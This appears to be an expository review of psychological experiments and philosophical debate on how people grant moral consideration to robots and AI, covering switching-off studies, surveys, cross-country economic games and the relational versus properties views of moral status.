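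One explanation is that people treat robots considerately only in an emergency. Another is that answers about imaginary emergencies are a poor guide to behaviour, because people who say they would let five people die for a robot don't have to do it. Nientimp and colleagues examined a third possibility, that the 2021 task offered nothing useful to a robot. They asked 180 people to rate how useful various objects were to humans and to robots, on a scale from 0 to 10. The objects in the original task scored 5.76 for humans and 1.30 for robots. A new set, which included USB sticks, routers and cables, scored 4.71 for humans and 4.66 for robots.

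Another 200 people then did the task online with the new objects, for partners they knew only from a picture and a description. This time they made considerate choices for robots. The effect was 7% for a robot described as having feelings and intentions and 6.8% for one described neutrally. For human partners, the figures were 11.3% and 2.6%. The apparent indifference to robots therefore partly disappeared when the experimenters replaced the stationery with objects more useful to robots. The description of a robot's inner life still made no difference to how people treated it.

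Nientimp and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people remain less considerate towards robots than towards humans. These percentages do not clearly show that, since they average about 7% for both kinds of partner. But the lack of a clear difference does not prove that people treat the two alike. The new objects were not perfectly matched (a radio antenna scored 5.44 for robots and 4.36 for humans), and the researchers admit that people may find it easy to be generous with a cable they do not much want.

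*The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities* (Harris and Anthis, 2021) reviewed 294 academic works on whether we should give machines moral consideration. Most were works of philosophy, law or computing, and psychologists led only 20. Harris and Anthis scored each author's position, where they could, from 1 (forcefully against moral consideration) to 5 (forcefully in favour), and the average was 3.8. These authors thought the topic worth writing about, so the average is probably higher than it would be among scholars in general.

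In five surveys that asked whether artificial entities might deserve moral consideration in the future, agreement ranged from 9.4% to 70%. The surveys worded the question differently and sampled different groups, including students in several countries and members of a transhumanist association. Each figure mostly reflects whom the researchers asked and how they worded the question, so it is a poor measure of the public's view of robots.

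In 2020 Christoph Bartneck and Merel Keijsers found no significant difference between people's ratings of how morally acceptable it was to abuse a human and to abuse a robot. But eight other publications in Harris and Anthis's review give evidence that people grant machines less moral consideration than humans. Both findings can be right, because a person may think it just as unacceptable to beat a robot as to beat a man, but still choose to save the man from a fire. People who rate abuse are judging what the abuser does, which can look vicious even if the target feels nothing, as in Sparrow's example of the butlers. When people have to choose between a robot and a human, they compare the two victims and usually choose the human.

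Each experiment measures one response, and the responses can vary separately. We therefore cannot infer from Bartneck and Keijsers's result that people give robots and humans equal moral status, or from participants' obedience in the shock-machine experiment that people find any treatment of robots acceptable.

### Robots that can hold a conversation

None of the robots in these experiments could converse freely. Horstmann's Nao spoke prewritten lines that a hidden experimenter selected. Fraune's Naos introduced themselves and said they looked forward to the game. Even the study published in 2026 used Cozmos that participants had borrowed in 2021. These results therefore don't show how people will treat robots that use language models to answer whatever anyone says to them.

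There are reasons to expect a stronger effect. When the Nao asked to stay on, a fixed script would have offered little reply to a participant who asked "Why?" A robot that could explain its fear, refer to something the participant had told it earlier and propose a compromise might persuade more than 13 people in 43. Nientimp and colleagues also mention research on people who have formed intense emotional relationships with chatbots, even though chatbots have no body.

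But people may also get used to such machines. Many of these experiments draw on a theory from the 1990s, the *media equation*, according to which people apply social rules to computers and other media without thinking. In an early experiment, the communication researcher Clifford Nass and his colleagues found that people were polite to desktop computers. When Evelien Heyselaar, another member of the team behind the Cozmo study, repeated the experiment in 2023, participants no longer treated the computer as if it were a person. She suggested that the theory may apply only while a technology is new. If she is right, a protest that moved students in 2018 may have less effect on people who argue with a talking machine every day. However, her result may not apply to robots, because a desktop computer is very unlike a robot that looks up and pleads. A direct test would repeat the switching-off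 experiment with two robots, one limited to the original plea and the other free to argue its case. It would also compare people who use talking machines daily with people who rarely do.

### Which effects are well supported

Favouritism towards robot teammates has the best support. Fraune had found it in earlier experiments with robots that had little more than a head and eyes, and it appeared again with humanoid and wheeled robots. In the 2020 study, participants favoured robot teammates over human opponents by a sizeable margin in the noise blasts (a partial eta squared of about 0.24), but overall they did not rate robot teammates as more likeable or more useful than human opponents. These experiments all used the noise task, so they do not show whether people would also give up money or time for a robot on their own side.

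There is also good evidence that a social job leads people to attribute more feeling to a robot. Wang and Krumhuber found this effect in four samples. In the three that used a 100-point scale, social robots scored 10 to 13 points higher than economic robots, but still well below the midpoint. The evidence that a social job also makes people more protective of robots is limited to one imaginary accident, where the difference was 0.65 points.

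A robot's protest probably makes people more reluctant to switch it off. One experiment with 85 people cannot establish how large the effect is, but a difference of 13 people to one is unlikely to be due to chance. Harris and Anthis also cite earlier research in which people gave a robot more moral consideration if it responded verbally to harm. The effect of a story is much less certain and needs a new experiment planned in advance to test the motionless toy.

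Humanising a robot has no reliable effect across situations. It appeared to help robots in life-and-death dilemmas, but it failed twice in everyday choices, the second time with objects that a robot could use. The evidence is thinnest on whether people become more considerate towards a robot as they live with it, which is the question that matters most to someone like the resident with the seal. The Cozmo study found no such change, but its participants had their robots for three days, whereas the resident has had her seal for a year.

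## How judgements differ from one observer to another

Everyone who heard Horstmann's Nao robot beg to stay on heard the same plea, but most switched it off and some left it on. Chance may explain some of this difference, since the same student might have decided differently on another day. But if some people are reliably gentler with robots than others, we can ask who they are and whether they are gentler with every robot or only with certain ones.

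### Dividing up the disagreement

Suppose three people rate how wrong it would be to kick each of three robots, from 0 (not wrong at all) to 10 (extremely wrong). The ratings in this table are invented.

| Observer (invented) | Robot seal | Robot dog | Welding arm | Observer's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 9 | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| Ben | 9 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Cleo | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot's average | 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

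Ada's average is two points above the overall average of 5 and Cleo's is two points below it, so the observers differ in how much they object to kicking robots in general. The robots also differ, with the seal averaging two points above 5 and the welding arm two points below. If these were the only differences, we could predict each rating by adding them to the overall average. Ben's own average is 5, so he should give the seal 7 and the dog 5, but he gives them 9 and 3. Statisticians call these gaps between the actual and predicted ratings the *interaction* between observer and robot. The high rating for the seal reflects something about Ben and the seal together, since Ben isn't especially protective of robots in general and Cleo doesn't share his fondness for this one.

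To compare the three sources of variation, we square each difference and add up the squares over all nine ratings. The total is 64. Differences between observers and differences between robots each contribute 24 (37.5%), and the interaction, which is the variation left over, contributes 16 (25%).

These shares may partly reflect passing whims. We could only find out that Ben's 9 for the seal was partly a whim by asking him again and getting a different rating, such as 7. The shares also depend on which robots and observers are in the table, so there is no fixed percentage of moral judgement about robots that depends on the observer. For example, if we replaced the welding arm with a second furry seal, the robots would differ less from one another and the observers' share would probably rise.

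Jaeger and Wilks (2023), in *The relative importance of target and judge characteristics*, divided the variation in moral concern for humans, animals and other entities in the same way. Their two studies had 836 participants from the Netherlands, the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. The person judging, the entity judged and the interaction between the two each explained a substantial amount of the variation, and the interaction explained as much as either of the others. Nobody appears to have published the same analysis for a range of robots. The proportions might well be different, because most people know much more about dogs and pigs than about robots, so their ratings of robots may involve more guesswork.

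A large interaction does not favour the view that moral status lies in the relation between a robot and an observer over the properties view, which can explain it just as easily. If Ben believed that the seal can feel and the dog cannot, and cared about nothing else, he would give the same ratings without any special relationship to the seal. We can calculate from the ratings where people disagree, but we need other evidence to find out why.

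### Disagreement about what matters

Observers may judge robots differently because they disagree about which capacities matter morally. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed 767 members of the public on how much various capacities contribute to whether an entity deserves moral consideration, which it defined much as philosophers do. About 44% said that emotions contribute "a great deal", while 11% said they do not contribute at all. For intelligence, the figures were 25% and 14%.

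On a scale from 0 to 4, people rated the importance of emotions at 2.80 on average and that of intelligence at 2.35. The standard deviation for each was about 1.4, so individual ratings of either one varied much more than the two averages differed. Two people who agree about what a robot can do may therefore reach opposite conclusions about what we owe it. The question was abstract, though, and someone who says that intelligence matters a great deal may still ignore it when an intelligent robot is in the way.

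People also have different ideas of what treating a robot well involves. Banks (2021), in *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy*, showed 442 Americans a video of a robot called Ray. Some saw a humanoid with a woman's face, some a six-legged, spider-like machine, and some a stationary device with one eye, but all three gave the same speech in the same voice. Participants then wrote short stories about people who treated Ray in particular ways, such as caring for it, being unfair to it, or treating it as something that deserves liberty.

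When Banks asked for stories about harm, participants most often described physical attacks (131 mentions). They also described verbal attacks, such as calling Ray a can opener or a microwave (54), and treating Ray as a mere object (51). In the stories about unfairness, the most common theme was keeping Ray apart from others (108). One participant imagined Ray arriving at a deli in a party of four and the hostess asking whether they meant three. Others thought it would be unfair to unplug Ray so that someone could charge a phone, or to treat it in a way that would void its warranty. The stories about care often involved polite conversation or friendship (126), acknowledging Ray as something like a person (92), and protecting it from damage (75).

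These stories show what people can imagine when a researcher asks them to, which may be very different from what they believe. Banks told participants that a human was treating Ray harmfully or with care, and left out answers that rejected this premise altogether. One participant could also supply several mentions. So we can't use the 131 mentions of physical attack to estimate how many Americans think it is possible to wrong a robot.

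The stories contain a disagreement that surveys would probably miss. Some participants, when asked how someone might keep Ray pure, described hiding it in a secluded place where nothing could contaminate it. Others, when asked about oppression, described shutting it in a room away from other beings. The two groups were given different instructions, so they might have agreed about any single case. But two people who both want to do right by a robot could apparently do opposite things, with one isolating it and the other letting it out.

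### Seeing minds in machines

People differ in how readily they attribute minds to machines and other non-human things. In 2010 the psychologists Adam Waytz, John Cacioppo and Nicholas Epley published a questionnaire that measures this tendency. It has 15 questions about how far animals, natural things and devices have traits such as consciousness, free will and emotions. *Exploring the relationship between anthropomorphism and theory-of-mind in brain and behaviour* quotes one of them: "to what extent does the average robot have consciousness?" People answer each question on a scale from 0 to 10, so total scores run from 0 to 150. Waytz and his colleagues reported that people with higher scores also showed more moral concern for non-human things.

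Part of this connection may come from the questions. Someone who has just said that robots have emotions will probably feel some pressure to say that it matters how we treat them. The questionnaire may also miss people whose feelings and beliefs conflict. *Differential relationships between autistic traits and anthropomorphic tendencies* points out that the questionnaire requires abstract thinking about whether objects have minds. Another questionnaire covers everyday thoughts instead, such as the feeling that one's phone is being deliberately awkward. The Reddit user who would feel guilty about kicking Spot, but knew that it was not sentient, might give every machine a zero on Waytz's questions and still treat his phone as if it had feelings.

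For real social robots, the questionnaire predicts attitudes only weakly. In *“Cute Companion” or “Awful Thing”*, a study of attitudes to robot pets, people with higher anthropomorphism scores were more receptive to robots as companions, but the correlation was only 0.21 across 815 pairs of scores. The anthropomorphism scores therefore accounted for about 4% of the variation in receptivity. If we picked two people at random, the one with the higher score would be more receptive about 57 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. The scores accounted for about 6% of the variation in how alive the robots seemed. They also predicted how much people liked the robots, but the researchers found this effect only for Paro and Petit Qoobo, two animal-like robots. This is an interaction like the one in the invented table, because the observer's disposition mattered more for some robots than for others.

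A person may be willing to have a robot as a companion without giving it moral consideration. For example, someone may want a robot cat because it is easier to neglect than a real one.

Empathy is the other disposition that researchers often measure. In the mallet experiment, more empathic participants hesitated longer before striking the toy, and Banks suggests in her review of such work that a robot's story may make people hesitate only if they are already highly empathic. Experimenters can randomly assign the story but not empathy, so the hesitation could be due to some other trait that empathic people tend to share. For example, they may be more anxious about seeming callous in front of the experimenter, and hesitate for that reason rather than out of concern for the toy.

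### Robovie in the closet

Children are an obvious group to study because they have had less time to learn what adults say about machines. In 2012 the psychologist Peter Kahn and his colleagues published an experiment with 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15. Each child spent about fifteen minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot that the experimenters secretly controlled. The child and the robot talked and started a game. An experimenter then interrupted Robovie's turn and put the robot in a closet, despite its objections that this was unfair and that it was afraid of the dark.

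In interviews afterwards, most of the children said that Robovie had feelings and could be a friend. Just over half thought it was wrong to put it in the closet. The children thought Robovie deserved fair treatment, but most saw nothing wrong with buying and selling it, and they did not think it should be paid for its work or allowed to vote. They gave the robot some, but not all, of the moral protection they would give a person.

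The 15-year-olds were less inclined than the younger children to see Robovie as a being with a mind and a moral claim, though more than half of them still did so to some extent. Teenagers may understand better how robots work, or they may have been more embarrassed to tell an adult that they felt sorry for one. Kahn's team interviewed each child only once, so they could not observe anyone's opinion changing with age. Children born six years apart also grow up with different machines, which could explain some of the difference.

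In 2019 Kristyn Sommer and colleagues reported that children aged 4 to 10 placed robots between living beings and ordinary objects in moral worth. In 2023 Teresa Flanagan, Gavin Wong and Tamar Kushnir asked children aged 4 to 11 about two machines that many of them had at home, the Alexa voice assistant and the Roomba vacuum cleaner. The children generally thought it wrong to hit or yell at either, though the older ones found it slightly more acceptable. Children may be applying a rule they learned early, such as "don't hit", to anything that moves or talks, or they may object because they know a Roomba is expensive.

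The age differences in judgements about Robovie don't show that education corrects children's mistaken concern for robots or, as a relationalist might conclude, that it weakens a concern they were right to have. Both conclusions assume that we already know whether the 9-year-old or the 15-year-old is right.

### Owners and soldiers

People who live or work with a robot know it better than participants in a fifteen-minute experiment do. In 2003 Batya Friedman, Peter Kahn and Jennifer Hagman published an analysis of 6,438 messages from online forums about AIBO robot dogs. About 60% of the people who wrote about their AIBOs described them as having mental states, and nearly as many described a social bond with them. Only 12% attributed moral standing to the robot, for example by writing that it deserved respect or had rights.

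That figure probably underestimates how many owners cared about AIBO for its own sake. Nobody asked them, and people discussing batteries on a forum may not think to mention that their robot deserves respect. People who write about their real dogs online do not often mention it either. On the other hand, people who join a forum about a robot are likely to be unusually keen on it. The messages do at least show that many owners could speak of AIBO as a companion with moods and intentions without drawing any moral conclusion from that.

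Julie Carpenter interviewed 23 members of the US military who used robots to dispose of bombs. They described the robots as tools, but some gave them names, and some said they had felt frustration, anger or sadness when one was destroyed. They said these feelings did not affect their work. A soldier may be sad about losing a robot because it had protected his friends, or because he now has to walk up to the next bomb himself, so his sadness need not be for the robot.

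Both studies leave cause and effect unclear. AIBO owners may have cared about their robots because they owned them, or they may have bought an expensive robot dog because they were already inclined to care about one. This problem is smaller for Carpenter's soldiers, since the army issues their robots. But soldiers with robots differ from civilians in many other ways, and Carpenter had no comparable group of soldiers without robots.

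To test whether acquaintance with robots leads people to give them more moral consideration, researchers could recruit several hundred people who want a robot pet, give robots to a random half and make the others wait a year. They would measure both groups' attitudes at the start and end of the year. If the people with robots ended up giving robots more moral consideration than those on the waiting list, acquaintance would be the likely cause. The Cozmo study measured people before and after, but it was much shorter and had no waiting-list group.

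### The American public

Better evidence about the general public comes from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey (AIMS), which the Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, began in 2021. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) reports that moral concern for AI welfare rose significantly between 2021 and 2023. The latest published results come from November and December 2024. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) urges caution in interpreting the trends.

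In a 2024 survey of 1,099 adults whose age, sex, region, ethnicity, education and income closely matched the census, 17% believed that sentient robots or AIs already exist, 45% believed that they do not, and 38% were not sure. Some of the disagreement about how to treat machines therefore probably comes from disagreement about what they are like. A defender of the properties view will expect people's moral judgements to converge if they can settle that question. Two thirds of the sample supported a ban on developing sentient AI, but this is weak evidence of their sympathies, because someone might want a ban to protect the machines from suffering or to protect people from the machines. The questions also mention robots and AIs together, and by late 2024 many respondents may have been thinking of chatbots.

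The researchers put the same questions to 1,510 Americans recruited through Prolific, a website that psychologists often use to find participants. This sample differed from the nationally representative one on 82% of the questions. It showed less moral concern for AI, by 0.43 points on the survey's index, which the standard error implies is a little under half a standard deviation. A person picked at random from the nationally representative sample would show more concern than one picked from the Prolific sample about five times in eight.

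This is surprising if familiarity with AI makes people care more about it. The Prolific participants were more likely to own an AI or robotic device (43%, against 29%) and more than twice as likely to have had a conversation with one (64%, against 29%). They also read and watched more about AI, and people who did so tended to show more moral concern for it, yet the Prolific participants showed less. Something else must have outweighed the effect, but differences in age, sex, income, politics and experience of AI, among other things, together explained only about 4% of the gap in moral concern.

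This 4% concerns the gap between two samples, not how much age or politics affects individuals. If two samples contain equal numbers of liberals, politics cannot explain why the samples differ, however strongly it affects each person's answer. But the result makes it risky to generalise from one group of volunteers. Banks, for example, recruited participants through Prolific and matched them to the population by sex, race, age and politics, but the AIMS comparison suggests that such matching may not be enough. The problem is less serious in experiments that assign volunteers to conditions at random, because these mainly compare the groups with each other.

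### Are Japanese people readier to care about robots?

Many people believe that the Japanese are more accepting of robots than people elsewhere. The usual explanation is that Japan has a tradition of animism and that Buddhists there believe objects can have souls. The funerals for AIBO robot dogs seem to fit this explanation, but a few ceremonies are weak evidence about a country of more than 120 million people. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) describes mixed evidence. A larger proportion of people in Japan than in the United States believe that robots can experience emotions. But a review of 50 studies suggested that people in Japan and Korea, who meet robots more often, see them less positively than people in countries such as the United States, Australia and France.

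Opinions about robots may also poorly predict how people act, so Karpus and colleagues had participants play games for money. They recruited 600 people in Japan and compared them with 604 Americans from an earlier study. Each participant played one game, once, with either another person or an AI.

In the Trust game, the first player can end the game at once, which gives each player 30 points, or leave the decision to the second player. The second player can then give each of them 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. The second player's choice is especially informative because the first player has already taken the risk of cooperating, so a selfish choice cannot be a precaution against being cheated. The table gives the percentage of second players who shared the points.

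| Second player's country | Shared with a human | Shared with an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 66% | 56% |
| United States | 75% | 34% |

The Americans were much less generous to the AI than to other people, and the Japanese only slightly less. This is another statistical interaction, between the participant's country and the kind of partner. Karpus and colleagues report it as a ratio of odds of 3.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 10.6). A ratio of 1 would have meant that the AI was at the same disadvantage in both countries.

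The other game was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players choose at the same time. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In Japan about 40% cooperated with each kind of partner. In the United States 49% cooperated with humans and 36% with the AI. Among players who expected their partner to cooperate, the ratio of odds was 1.8 (interval 0.5 to 5.9), so this game on its own is weak evidence of a difference between the countries. When the researchers combined the two games, the ratio was 2.8 (1.3 to 5.8).

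The evidence supports the conclusion that people exploit cooperative machines less often in Japan than in the United States. Karpus and colleagues write that people's readiness to do so is "absent in Japan", which is too strong. Japanese second players shared with the AI ten percentage points less often than with humans. This difference was not statistically significant, but the data are compatible with a fairly large one.

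The researchers also asked players how they felt afterwards. Among those who had exploited a cooperative AI, the Japanese rated their guilt at 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6 and the Americans at 0.7. Some of this difference may come from a reluctance among the Japanese to choose extreme answers, since their averages were closer to the middle of the scale for all six emotions in the questionnaire. They were less happy (5.1, against 5.7) and less relieved, but slightly more angry. Comparing responses within each country gives better evidence of concern for the AI. According to Karpus and colleagues, the Japanese felt much the same about exploiting an AI as about exploiting a person, while the Americans felt bad only about exploiting people. A national tendency to avoid extreme answers would affect both of a country's figures, so it would not easily produce this pattern.

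Even if we accept the result in full, it supports only part of the common belief that Japanese people are more ready to care about robots. That belief is still unproven for robots with bodies, and for moral consideration rather than cooperation. The AI in these games had no body, and participants knew it only from a short description of an AI being developed to be sensitive to the outcomes of its decisions in a similar way to humans. People who share points with such a partner may be following a rule of fair play without thinking that the AI can lose anything. The experiment also did not test whether animism explains the difference between the countries. The difference remained when the researchers took account of how religious participants said they were, but a person can bring a broken doll to a temple without considering herself religious.

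Differences between countries can also be small compared with the differences within them. *Predictors of explicit and implicit anthropomorphism in house facades* compares scores on a nine-question version of Waytz's questionnaire in three countries, with about a hundred people in each. The average score out of 90 was 38.4 in Germany, 34.3 in Canada and 33.3 in Denmark. Nationality accounted for less than 4% of the variation in scores. A randomly chosen German would score higher than a randomly chosen Dane only about 63 times in 100. Japan may differ from these countries more than they differ from one another, but the gap would have to be much larger before anyone could tell from a person's nationality whether she sees a mind in a machine.

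## Whether people respond morally before they attribute a mind

A person who believes that her robot can feel will probably treat it gently, but she may also come to believe that it can feel because she has been treating it gently. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh think that the treatment usually comes first, and that people "find" a being's properties only after they have decided that it counts morally. Critics object that people have reasons for forming a relation with a robot, and that those reasons lie in the robot's properties.

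### The return of the properties

Sætra (2021), in *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights*, calls the relational view a camouflaged version of the properties view, because a thing's properties determine how we relate to it. Abootaleb Safdari (2025), in *An Outline of Enactive Relationalism in the Philosophy of Robotics*, similarly finds Coeckelbergh's version superficial because it risks slipping back into the approach it was meant to avoid. Sven Nyholm objects more mildly in *Humans and Robots* (2020). He thinks Gunkel is probably right that we do not usually list a being's non-moral properties and then reason our way to moral consideration, but he holds that properties, especially mental ones, help determine which treatment is appropriate.

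Sætra uses Paro to develop the objection. If I owe something only to the Paro I have come to know, I owe nothing to the others. If the potential for a relation is enough, every Paro deserves consideration, but only because the model has features that attract people, and those features are properties. Sætra also asks whether the properties that matter are real or perceived. If a robot must really have the capacities for a mutual relationship, he thinks even the most sophisticated robots don't qualify. If perceived properties are enough, a child's security blanket may also deserve consideration.

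Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply that they never meant to discard properties. Coeckelbergh had kept a place for apparent features in 2010, and they say the relational view only changes the role of properties, which follow the moral response instead of producing it. They also reverse Sætra's charge, writing that the properties view is just as likely to have always been a camouflaged relationalism, which mistakes an effect of our dealings with others for the cause of those dealings.

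The two sides are partly talking about different properties. Sætra is clearly right that features such as a robot seal's soft fur affect how people relate to it, although "determine" is too strong, since two people often respond differently to the same machine. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh are mainly concerned with the capacities that moral theories treat as grounds of moral status, such as a capacity for pleasure. Both claims could be true of one resident if the fur led her to stroke the seal and, after months of stroking it, she started to think that it enjoyed this.

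### Causes and reasons

Suppose a woman hears a baby scream in the next flat and gets up to help before thinking about its mind. She says that the baby is in pain only when someone asks her. Her response came first, but the baby's pain is still the reason she should go. Suppose also that a man reads in a brochure that his robot can feel, believes it and becomes gentle with the robot. He attributed a mind before he responded, but if the brochure is false, the robot has no feelings that could give him a reason to be gentle.

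The cause of a moral response is therefore a separate question from its justification. Even if experiments showed that everyone responds first and attributes a mind later, a defender of the properties view could say that the response is right only when the robot has a mind. A relationalist could say, if everyone attributed a mind first, that people's relation with the robot justified their concern but that they were giving the wrong reason for it.

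Findings about what causes a judgement can still affect how far we should trust it. If people believe a robot feels pain because they have already decided that someone wronged it, their belief is not independent evidence that anyone did. In that case, we should also give little weight to the impressions of people who have just watched somebody kick a robot when we try to find out whether it can feel.

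### Harm and the mind of the victim

In 2013 the psychologists Adrian Ward, Andrew Olsen and Daniel Wegner published experiments in which people read about a robot, a patient in a persistent vegetative state or a dead person. When someone in the story deliberately harmed the robot, patient or corpse, readers attributed more capacity for pain to the victim, and more mind in general. PsyPost's *People attribute minds to robots and corpses that are targets of harm* (2013) presents this as a sign that victimisation can lead us to perceive minds where we normally see none. Unintentional harm did not have the same effect. When the victim was a fully conscious human, harm led readers to attribute somewhat less mind to them.

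The usual explanation is that people understand a moral act as involving two parties, one who acts and one who feels the result. When they see apparent cruelty but nobody who could suffer from it, they infer a victim. Psychologists call this *dyadic completion*. The explanation fits Gunkel and Coeckelbergh's view, because it has people seeing the scene as moral before they attribute a mind to anything in it.

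Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, repeated the robot experiment twice, with 429 and 677 people, and preregistered their hypotheses and analyses. Participants read that a Dr Richardson regularly either oils the circuits of a robot called George or stabs a scalpel into its sensors. Half the participants also read that George could detect and show emotions, and the other half read that it had no emotional abilities. The table gives participants' average agreement that George can feel pain, on a scale from 1 to 7.

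| Experiment and description of George | Stabbed | Oiled |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, first experiment: shows emotions | 2.95 | 2.61 |
| 2024, first experiment: no emotional abilities | 2.09 | 1.84 |
| 2024, repeat: shows emotions | 2.73 | 2.14 |
| 2024, repeat: no emotional abilities | 1.57 | 1.34 |

Stabbing George raised ratings of whether it could feel pain by 0.2 to 0.6 points, and describing it as emotional raised them by 0.8 to 1.2 points. Every average was well below the midpoint of 4, so participants mostly rejected this idea, even when Richardson was stabbing George.

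The effect of the stabbing was statistically reliable, but some of it may have nothing to do with morality. In the repeat, the story emphasised that Richardson knew his actions were harmful to George. A reader could sensibly infer from this that George could be harmed.

Ward and his colleagues had reported that harm increased the mind people attributed to the robot overall, but Wieringa and colleagues did not replicate this increase in either experiment. The estimated effects were −0.05 and −0.01 points on the seven-point scale, and both confidence intervals lay within 0.25 points of zero. Wieringa and colleagues describe two effects that cancel out. Harm increases perceived pain, which increases the mind attributed to the robot, but harm also decreases attributed mind directly. They suggest that the direct decrease may be dehumanisation, by which people excuse the harm.

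That explanation is not needed to account for the figures, which would be the same if the stabbing changed people's answers about pain but not their other answers. The overall effect is the sum of the part that runs through pain and the remaining part. Stabbing raised the pain ratings, and people who credited George with more pain also credited it with more of a mind in other ways, so the part that runs through pain had to be positive. In the first experiment, that part was 0.13 and the overall effect was −0.05, so the remaining part had to be −0.18.

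Pictures give a somewhat different result from stories. In *Avatars in Pain*, Swiderska and Küster (2018) compared robotic and human-like faces with and without a wound, and people attributed more mind to the wounded ones. In *Seeing the mind of robots*, Küster and Swiderska (2020) showed each of 253 people a human or robotic face, burned or unburned, with either a taser or a flower pot pointed at it. People again attributed more mind to the burned faces, and it made no difference whether a taser or a flower pot was pointed at them.

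That result is hard to explain with dyadic completion, because aiming a taser at an unhurt robot also looks wrong. It fits Sætra's objection better, because a burn is a visible feature of the face. But a burn also shows that something happened to the robot, so the pictures cannot fully separate the robot's features from its treatment.

### Helping a broken robot

Kindness may have a similar effect to harm. Tanibe, Hashimoto and Karasawa (2017), in *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it*, wrote a story about HK-12, a relative's housework robot, which breaks down and waves its arms meaninglessly. In one version the reader repairs it with a screwdriver, and in another moves it to the next room. In two others the reader watches the relative do these things. The 129 participants, mostly young adults, were acquaintances of the researchers and their assistants.

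People who imagined repairing HK-12 themselves credited it with a greater capacity for pleasure than people who imagined moving it (p = 0.004). This difference did not appear when the relative did the repair (p = 0.87). Those who imagined repairing the robot themselves also granted it more moral rights and were more reluctant to throw it away, though the evidence for these effects was weaker (p = 0.04 and 0.03). The effect on the robot's perceived capacity to feel in general was not statistically significant.

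The helpers and onlookers had the same information about HK-12, so the difference between them is what a relationalist would hope to find. But the helping may not have caused it. The helpers read that they "worried about HK-12" before they repaired it, while the people who moved it read nothing similar. The helpers therefore had to imagine concern as well as a repair, and the concern alone may have been enough to produce the difference.

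Tanibe and colleagues believe that helping led people to perceive pleasure, and that this led them to grant rights. If so, each side of the dispute is right about one step, since people attribute a mind after the treatment but before they give moral consideration. But participants answered all the questions in one sitting, after reading the story. The data would also fit a different sequence, in which helping made people feel that HK-12 deserved care, and this feeling made them credit it with pleasure.

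### Putting a price on a machine's pictures

*On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI* (Lima, Zhunis and colleagues, 2021) describes two studies designed around Gunkel's and Coeckelbergh's claims. They used a picture-generating program instead of a robot. In one study, 140 people rated the program's capacities and priced each of ten pictures between $0 and $10,000. Half priced the pictures first and half rated the program first. If dealing with the program's work leads people to see a mind in it, those who priced the pictures first should have given it higher ratings.

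On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated the program's capacity to feel at 0.42, compared with 0.25 among those who rated it first. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13). In the other study, 263 people also saw how others had valued each picture, and for some of them the researchers tripled these values or cut them to a third. Participants then rated how far the program deserved protection, could have rights and so on. The average rating was 1.17 out of 4, and the values people saw did not significantly affect it.

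One result in the first study suggested the opposite order, with judgements about the program's mind affecting how people related to it. People who had just rated the program's mind priced its pictures at $2,149 on average, while people who had not yet done so priced them at $3,244. Lima and colleagues suggest that thinking about the program's lack of a mind made its work seem less valuable, and that properties and relations may be intertwined. The difference did not recur in the second study, perhaps because seeing other people's prices had a stronger effect.

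The lack of an effect on moral standing counts only slightly against the relational view. Lima and colleagues chose a sample large enough to reliably detect medium-sized effects but not small ones. They also acknowledge that looking at pictures may be too weak a substitute for the social interactions that Gunkel and Coeckelbergh write about. A resident who strokes her robot seal every day has a relation with it that someone paid a small fee to price ten pictures does not have with the program. In their editorial *Should Robots Have Standing?*, Gunkel, Gerdes and Coeckelbergh (2022) reasonably treat the study as informative about the limits of moral status attribution.

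### When capacities change treatment

Other experimenters have varied what a machine seems able to do and then observed how people treat it. Lima and colleagues cite work by de Melo, Gratch and Carnevale, in which people playing economic games offered more money to computer systems that expressed emotion than to those that did not. Nijssen's 2019 dilemmas about saving a robot produced similar results. Gunkel and colleagues report a survey by Maartje de Graaf's Dutch team, which found that willingness to grant robots rights depends largely on the capacities people believe robots have or will have. The survey is weaker evidence than the games, because support for robot rights may itself lead people to credit robots with more abilities.

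However, attributing more mind to a robot does not always change moral judgement. Describing George's emotions affected how much pain people attributed to it far more than the stabbing did, but Wieringa and colleagues found no reliable sign that the description made the stabbing seem more wrong. The averages leaned that way in both experiments (p = 0.08 each time). Participants may have condemned Richardson mainly for his malice, which was the same whatever George could feel. They thought slightly better of him for oiling George when it showed emotions, but only in the repeat experiment.

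Coeckelbergh could also question what these descriptions test. He thinks language is one of the things that shape how a robot appears, and a paragraph that calls George emotional is an example of such language. The participants read someone else's description of a robot with emotional abilities but never met one.

### Which comes first

The influence seems to run both ways. Harm to a robot makes people slightly more likely to think it can feel pain, and helping it may do the same for pleasure. A robot's apparent capacities also affect the mind people attribute to it and, in some settings, how they treat it. This evidence is too mixed to show that people *always* respond morally first and attribute the properties afterwards. The difference between helpers and onlookers suggests that people don't always start from the robot's mind either.

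There is some evidence against the idea that people attribute a mind only after they have responded morally. Wieringa and colleagues cite research on acts that people consider impure although they seem to harm nobody. Participants saw more victims in such acts when they had to answer quickly than when they had time to think. If people looked for a suffering victim to justify a verdict they had already reached, extra time should have helped them find one. Seeing a victim may instead be part of the first reaction. This research was not about robots, however, so the finding may not apply to them.

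A better test would separately vary whether people care for a robot and what they learn about its capacities, and would follow them over time. Researchers could lend several hundred people the same model of robot pet for two months. A random half would look after it every day, while the others would keep it switched on in the living room without having to look after it. Before the robot arrived, half of each group would watch an engineer open one, trace its whimper to a sound file and explain why nothing inside it could register pain. The rest would watch an equally long demonstration of the battery. Every week, participants would rate the robot's capacity to feel. On a different day, they would decide how much of their fee to give up to spare it from a destructive test, knowing that they would not get the robot back either way.

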